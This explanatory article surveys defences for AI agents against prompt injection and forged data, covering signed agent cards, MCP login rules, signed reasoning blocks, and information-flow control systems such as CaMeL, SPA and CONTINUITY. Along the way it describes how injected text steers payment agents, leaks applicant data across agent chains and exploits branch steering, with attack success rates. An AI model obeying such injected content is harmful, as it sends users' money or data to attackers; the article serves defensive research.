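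Version 1.0 lets publishers sign these cards. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, software first puts the card into a standard form so that spacing and field order cannot affect the digest. It then checks the signature with a public key from a published set. The software project AG2 notes that the signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it on, whereas an encrypted connection authenticates only the connection.

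Signing an agent's card is optional, according to the vendor guide *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, which says that clients should verify a signature when there is one. A client that did only this would accept a false card with no signature. It could also accept one signed with the attacker's own key, if it fetched the key from wherever the card pointed. The guide therefore advises operators to decide in advance which signers they accept. A card's signature covers only the card, not the messages the agent sends afterwards, so a later message saying "approved" needs its own proof.

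The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Its 28 July 2026 revision removes the opening handshake between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Instead, clients should name themselves in each request, and servers in each result. These names are self-declared, so they are useful for logs but don't prove who sent a message.

The rules for logins are stricter. A client must keep its credentials for each authorization server (the service that grants access) separate and never use them with another. When a login response names the server that issued it, the client must compare that name with the one it expected. These rules stop an impostor from collecting credentials meant for another server. The revision does not add signatures to the content of tool results.

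The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a mechanism similar to the payment tag. When a tool server needs confirmation, it now returns a question and some saved state, and the client sends the state back with the answer. In an example from the MCP announcement, the question is whether to delete three files, and the state contains their names in an encoding that anyone can reverse. If a client could change those names, a user who agreed to delete one set of files would be authorizing the deletion of others.

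As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the final specification therefore requires servers to treat returned state as if an attacker controlled it and to protect its integrity wherever it affects authorization. Developers still choose the keys and the replay rules. CometAPI, a vendor, advises them to use an HMAC or authenticated encryption that covers the user, the operation, its important parameters, an expiry time and, where replay matters, a nonce. These fields are nearly the same as those in the payment example.

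### Signed reasoning

Signatures can also protect a model's own reasoning from forgery. Developers whose Claude agents use tools have to return the model's earlier reasoning with later requests. The reasoning comes in an encrypted "thinking block" with a signature field, which the API uses to verify that Claude generated the block, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. A developer's program therefore cannot invent a block and pass it off as Claude's. This check does not cover an email written in the style of reasoning, because the email arrives as a tool result and has no thinking block to verify.

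For a time, the signatures on encrypted reasoning blocks did not tie each block to the conversation it came from. In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) questioned why the blocks had signatures at all. In August, Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reported this gap in blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and said that each provider seemed to authenticate all its blocks with one global key. Authentic blocks also worked in other conversations, for other users and with other models, and the researchers used this to recover hidden reasoning. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the finding, showed that anyone can see such blocks in OpenAI's developer interface.

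Anthropic has since added a stricter check, described in its *Preserved thinking*. The interface returns an error if a block comes back with a different system prompt, tools or messages from those that produced it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. On several of these models, a block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

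Anthropic's stated aim is to stop others from training models on Claude's reasoning, not to stop prompt injection. The check detects later changes to the history before a block, but not false content that was already there when Claude wrote the block. Anthropic advises developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after it. Those blocks are genuine, but Claude wrote them after reading the injection.

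Binding also breaks some legitimate work. Developers who shorten old messages or change tools midway must adapt their programs or lose the earlier reasoning. Signature checks can also fail for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes an incident on 23 January in which blocks from one cloud platform caused errors when developers sent them to another.

### Trusted labels and genuine tools

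Some labels are described as cryptographic but rely on the model to enforce them. For example, Maiti's framework attaches a metadata envelope that identifies each message's sender. A stranger cannot edit the envelope, but the model is only instructed to trust it above anything in the message. A stranger's message could still lead the model to ignore that instruction, or could include a fake second envelope. Maiti calls this layer "the most brittle" of the system's four, because the others work whether or not the model follows instructions. The study reports no attack success rates for the envelope. Its claim to address nine of the 11 cases in *Agents of Chaos* is based on an untested matching of defences to attacks.

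A genuine tool can also sign text written by a stranger. In the system that Rajagopalan and Rao describe, each tool signs its results. If the mail tool signs a whole email, its signature covers both the real sender field and a false second email that a stranger typed into the body. Both pass the check because the signature accurately certifies what was in the mailbox. Signing each field separately would let a program confirm the sender, but the model would still read the false email in the body.

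### Summaries that mix sources

A signature covers exact characters, so it does not apply to a summary of the text. Suppose the mail agent reads a signed order that lists an account ending in 4417 and an unsigned email that lists one ending in 9902, then writes that the supplier should receive €3,400 in the account ending in 9902. The order's signature does not cover that sentence. The mail agent can sign the sentence, but its signature proves only that the mail agent wrote it.

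A chain of signatures back to the order does not solve this, because it shows only that the order was among the summary's sources, not that the account number came from there. A reader who sees a valid chain might even trust the number more. The furniture maker can avoid the problem by passing the original order along with the summary and having the payment program take the account number directly from the order. That works for fields that a program can find, but not for a judgment such as "the supplier seems to have changed banks", which appears in neither source.

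### Stolen and borrowed keys

Safin and colleagues showed that a token check does not stop an attacker who has the signing key. Keys can also be easy to steal, however strong the cryptography. Maiti's audit found 12 access keys in the startup file of a single agent, where any command the agent ran could read them. The fix was to have a separate program hold the keys and add them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them.

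Signing keys can also be kept in a separate program, so that an attacker who misleads the agent cannot copy them. The attacker can still have the agent request a signature, and will get a valid one if the program signs whatever it receives. The program therefore needs its own rules about what to sign, and the manager's approval key should be somewhere that no agent can reach. If a key is stolen, the company has to withdraw it and recheck everything signed since the theft, because forged approvals look the same as real ones.

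### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

When a thief sends a new account number from a timber supplier's mailbox, the email can pass every check on its origin. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured a similar problem in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses three signatures for each purchase. The user signs the request, the merchant signs the cart, and the user's wallet signs the payment. The merchant also writes the product descriptions that the shopping agent reads.

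In the first of three attacks, a description led the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This happened before a cart existed, so no signature covered it. In the second, the agent built a validly signed cart that did not match what the user had been shown. In the third, a single factual claim about stock or a product's lineage, with no command, moved the agent from a cheaper item to a more expensive one. The attacks succeeded 90, 56 and 73.3 percent of the time, respectively, on the Gemini Flash-Lite line, which AP2's sample agents use by default. The third worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, but one model from another company followed the claim only 1.2 percent of the time.

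AP2's designers did not expect signatures to prevent this. Their security document treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits inside the signed requests, such as a price range or a list of approved payees. But the sample agent for user-confirmed purchases leaves those limits empty.

Louck and colleagues added checks that do not depend on the model. Their software ties each payment lookup to the user's own session, so the agent cannot name another customer, and compares every line of the cart with the merchant's listing. These checks blocked the first two attacks with no false alarms in their tests. They cannot block the third attack, because the cart matches the listing exactly. Unless the user has stated a budget, the software can only flag spending that the user did not authorize and ask for confirmation. A clerk who sets a limit of €200 for varnish could still pay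 €190 when a suitable tin cost €120, and every signature would be valid.

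## Limiting actions by where the data came from

Even if a forged email fools the model that reads it, the furniture maker can still avoid paying the wrong account if that model cannot make payments and the payment software has a record that the account number came from an email. In information-flow control, software labels data by origin, carries the labels through every step and checks them before an action, so the protection doesn't depend on detecting the forgery.

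### A planner that never reads the email

Most of these systems build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison described in April 2023. One model, the planner, chooses the tool calls based on the user's request and never receives text from strangers. A second model, the reader, processes that text but cannot call tools. If the clerk asks the agent to pay the latest timber invoice, the planner has the reader extract the amount, and ordinary software stores the answer as a variable. The planner can use the variable in later steps without receiving its contents. A command hidden in the invoice could change the reader's answer, but it couldn't reach the planner.

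CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the planner write its whole plan in advance as a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planner writes the program in a restricted form of Python, based on the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. An interpreter then runs it, calling the tools and the reader as needed. The plan can contain conditions and loops, so an email may affect which planned steps run but cannot add new ones. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

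An agent following a fixed plan can still send money to a false account number. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records which sources each value came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks these records and allows or denies the call. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, one policy denies a password change unless the new password came from the user.

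### How a label stops a payment

Labels would be useless if a value lost them whenever a model summarised it or a program combined it with something else. A derived value therefore keeps the restrictions of all its inputs. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give each value *x* a confidentiality level C(x) and a trust level I(x). If the levels run in a single order from low to high, a value *z* made from *x* and *y* gets

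C(z) = max(C(x), C(y)) and I(z) = min(I(x), I(y)).

So *z* is as confidential as its most confidential input and no more trusted than its least trusted one. For example, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, even if it sounds reliable.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 118, and the planner's code takes the account number from the supplier's email:

| Step | Value | Sources on its label |
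|---|---|---|
| The clerk makes the request | Invoice 118 | Clerk |
| The order system returns the price | €3,400 | Order system |
| The mailbox tool returns the email | Text of the email | Outside sender |
| The reader extracts the account | Account ending 9902 | Outside sender |
| The code assembles the payment | €3,400 to the account ending 9902 | Clerk, order system, outside sender |
| The policy checks the payee's account | Payment refused | The account depends on an outside sender |

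The policy blocks the payment even if the supplier really has changed banks, because the label records where the account number came from, not whether it is correct. If the code had taken the account ending 4417 from the company's supplier records, the policy would have allowed the payment even with the email still in the mailbox, because none of the payment's values would depend on the email.

### When untrusted data decides what happens

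In the example, the plan copies the account number from the email into the payment, which is an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, untrusted data decides whether a step runs. Suppose the plan pays the supplier's account on file if an email confirms that the timber has left the warehouse. The amount and the account are trusted, and nothing from the email appears in the payment, but a stranger could still trigger it with a false confirmation.

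To catch this, the software also has to label the conditions that led to a step. If *p* stands for those conditions and x₁ to xₙ for the step's inputs, the step's trust level is

I(step) = min(I(p), I(x₁), …, I(xₙ)).

Every action after "if the email confirms" is then untrusted, even a payment whose details all come from the company's own records. Loops have the same effect. If the plan goes through this week's emails and pays the matching order for each one, the number of payments depends on the emails, so a strict policy blocks them all. This rule blocks many of the reactions to incoming data that make an agent useful. CaMeL's strict version tracks implicit flows this way. It stopped all the forged data in the tests by Choi and colleagues but lost most of its utility.

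### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injections in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document, a case that CaMeL's designers exclude from their threat model. The other was a scoring artefact, counted as a success because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

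Later reruns found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, without attacks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs on GPT-5.2 and 34 on MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on reduced both totals to 18. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks once on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the policies on, and CaMeL completed 49. It completed six of the 16 banking tasks, the same 37.5 percent as in Garby and colleagues' runs with the policies on. This agreement suggests that the policies, rather than the models' ability, limit how many banking tasks CaMeL can complete.

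Some of the drop in completed tasks comes from the benchmark itself. For example, paying a bill in a text file requires an account number from an untrusted file, so a policy against untrusted payees has to block the task. TypeGuard, another system that tracks labels, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its designers, quoted by Garby and colleagues, explain that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

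Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 banking attacks by what could stop them. In 97, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the planner from the reader should be enough. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed. A low attack success rate on this benchmark is therefore mostly evidence that the separation works, and only partly evidence that the labels do.

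Even the separation failed in one unusual task, which asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote code with a branch for every available tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could call any of those tools without changing the plan.

### SPA and requests on different days

CaMeL protects one request at a time. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If Tuesday's planner reads the saved details, a command inside them can influence the new plan, but without any data from Monday, the planner cannot identify which invoice to pay.

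Their system, SPA, saves each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. Later planners see only the description, which gives the data's format, what it represents and which request produced it. When a plan runs, it can retrieve the value with its original label, so an account number saved as untrusted is still untrusted when a later plan uses it.

SPA's plans use a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a saved value, calling a tool, calling the reader, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Because the language is limited, software can work out every label before any tool runs. The software rejects the whole plan if a tool call would break a rule. The planner gets no second attempt, because repeated feedback could teach it to get an unsafe plan past the check.

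Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their version that splits each task into two to five successive requests. All runs used GPT-5.4 nano, with 949 attacks in each configuration:

| Test | Labels enforced | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | Yes | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | No | 62.5% | 0.3% |
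| AgentDojo-MQ | Yes | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Enforcing the labels reduced utility on AgentDojo by 24 percentage points and prevented four attacks, all on a single banking task. This is a poor test of the labels, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly everything. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that few of the attacks were designed to lie dormant between requests. Even when they let later planners read the saved values, only 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded. The utility loss is better established. The label check rejected about 53 percent of AgentDojo runs, usually because a plan passed one tool's output to another tool that required trusted input.

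When an earlier request had saved the necessary result in memory, later plans retrieved it 95.4 percent of the time without label enforcement and 89.9 percent with it.

### Labels that disappear between agents

The furniture maker's agents also pass information to one another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the chain of agents. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an injected command. The directing agent's planner never saw the records, but its code put the summary into a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so its planner read the command, and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to a stranger.

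The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of labelled variables. The receiving planner may read the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output. It cannot see the variables, which hold everything that came from tools. For example, the furniture maker's mail agent could send the instruction "compare this invoice with the order" and pass the invoice itself as a variable.

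On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success across five models was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2 percent to zero reflects only about nine successful attacks, so the demonstration is stronger evidence of the problem than these averages. Security policies were off in all these runs, so they tested whether attackers could change the plans, not whether they could supply false values.

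*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) carries more of the security record from one component to the next. Ordinary components such as gateways and format converters can also drop a label or change an approved value. In one of the paper's examples, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's internal name, and a converter replaces the name with a bank account number. The converter's signature would show that the converter supplied the number, but not that the account belongs to the merchant. CONTINUITY therefore also requires a signed entry from a trusted directory that links the name to the account.

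The system lets outside data fill an important field if trusted software issues a "typed release", which allows one exact value from one source to fill one field for one task, within set limits. An invoice amount, for example, might have to be a whole number from 1 to 20,000 cents. If a component substitutes another amount, the release no longer applies, even if the new amount is within the limits. The last program before the payment checks the whole chain of records and refuses the payment if anything is missing.

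Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four areas of work, with 20 variations of each, for a total of 2,560 attacks. The full system prevented all of them from causing a harmful action, while the best partial combination of controls let 65.6 percent succeed. The full system also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and sent all 200 ambiguous ones to a person. No language model took part, and the same team wrote the faults and the checks. The 20 variations differed only in details such as names and amounts, so the attacks covered 128 distinct cases. Zheng and Yang present the results as a check that the software follows its rules, not as an estimate of how well it would withstand real attackers.

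### Ways to recover lost tasks

A typed release permits a flow that the basic rule would block. Garby and colleagues use a similar exception, called endorsement, in their agent Randori. The planner can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use, but only before the agent reads any outside data. For the furniture maker, a planner could endorse a new reference number from an email but should not be able to endorse a new bank account.

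On the 48 banking runs with MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without it, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. Endorsement accounts for only five of the 13 extra runs. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may account for much of the rest. The runs cover only 16 different tasks, so the figures are uncertain by 20 percentage points or more in either direction. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

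Stronger planners also reduce the drop in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, again with no policies. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 on those two. Better models seem to plan better without seeing the data, but they would not help with a task that a policy forbids.

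CaMeLoT, a system from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan against some of the policies before it runs. It also allows rules about the order of steps, such as requiring an approval before a payment. If the plan breaks a rule, the software gives the planner an example of the violation, and the planner can try again. This could rescue tasks that have a safe alternative, such as taking the account number from the supplier records. Nikolaou and colleagues switched off this kind of repair when they compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL, so they did not measure how many tasks it would recover.

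### Policies and bugs

Someone has to write the policies, and a missing rule can leave a dangerous tool unprotected. Girrens and Wang make this criticism of CaMeL, which has a separate policy for each tool. SPA applies one rule everywhere, but developers still have to decide how trusted each tool's inputs must be and how trustworthy its outputs are. In CaMeLoT, a language model can propose rules from a written request, and fixed software then checks the rules and translates them into logic. A person would still need to confirm that the rules match what the company wants. The work is manageable for a business with a few tools, since CaMeL has only 28 policies for all four AgentDojo workplaces. It would be much harder for a general assistant that can install new tools.

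Correct policies do not help if the interpreter loses the labels. Garby and colleagues found several such faults in CaMeL's code. For instance, when an untrusted value was inserted into a piece of text, the interpreter could label the result as trusted. Another fault can leak a secret through a branch that does not run. Suppose a public flag starts as "yes", and a line in the plan changes it to "no" only if a secret balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. Anyone who sees "yes" can infer that the balance is high.

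They responded by writing an interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that secret data cannot affect what an unauthorised observer sees, except by preventing a program from finishing. The theorem gives the same guarantee against untrusted data affecting trusted results, except through values that the planner has endorsed. The proof rules out a whole class of bugs, but only if developers have labelled the tools correctly. If they label the public mailbox as trusted, the interpreter will treat every stranger's email as trusted.

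### Tasks that are hard to plan in advance

An agent often learns what to do next from what it has just read. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failed tasks under CaMeL required a step that became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the fixed plan continued. The furniture maker's agent could similarly reconcile September's invoices when the clerk had asked for October's.

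Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, reply that many seemingly unpredictable tasks follow familiar patterns. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, but the paper's planner writes fallback branches in advance, for instance in case a cookie notice appears or a browser is already open. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

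The method retained up to 57 percent of the undefended performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, it retained 28.4 percent. The higher figure shows that planning in advance is possible for many of these tasks, but a company cannot make several attempts at an action such as a payment and keep only the best one.

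More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. Foerster and colleagues built a fake cookie notice that the reader reported as real, so the agent took the planned branch for closing it and clicked through to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. Neither comparing the page's code with the screenshot nor asking a second model reliably stopped it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that a trusted plan is not enough, and tests COBRA, a system that limits individual branches.

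### Correct labels on false facts

Both successful attacks on Randori used the same pairing of task and attack. The user asked the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner endorsed the file because the user's task depended on it. Without endorsement, the software blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of the genuine bill. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general, because the labels were correct and the user had asked for exactly this flow.

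Zheng and Yang similarly do not claim that CONTINUITY can detect false information from a trusted source. If a clerk at the furniture maker copies a thief's account number into the supplier records, every later payment will use a number with a trusted label.
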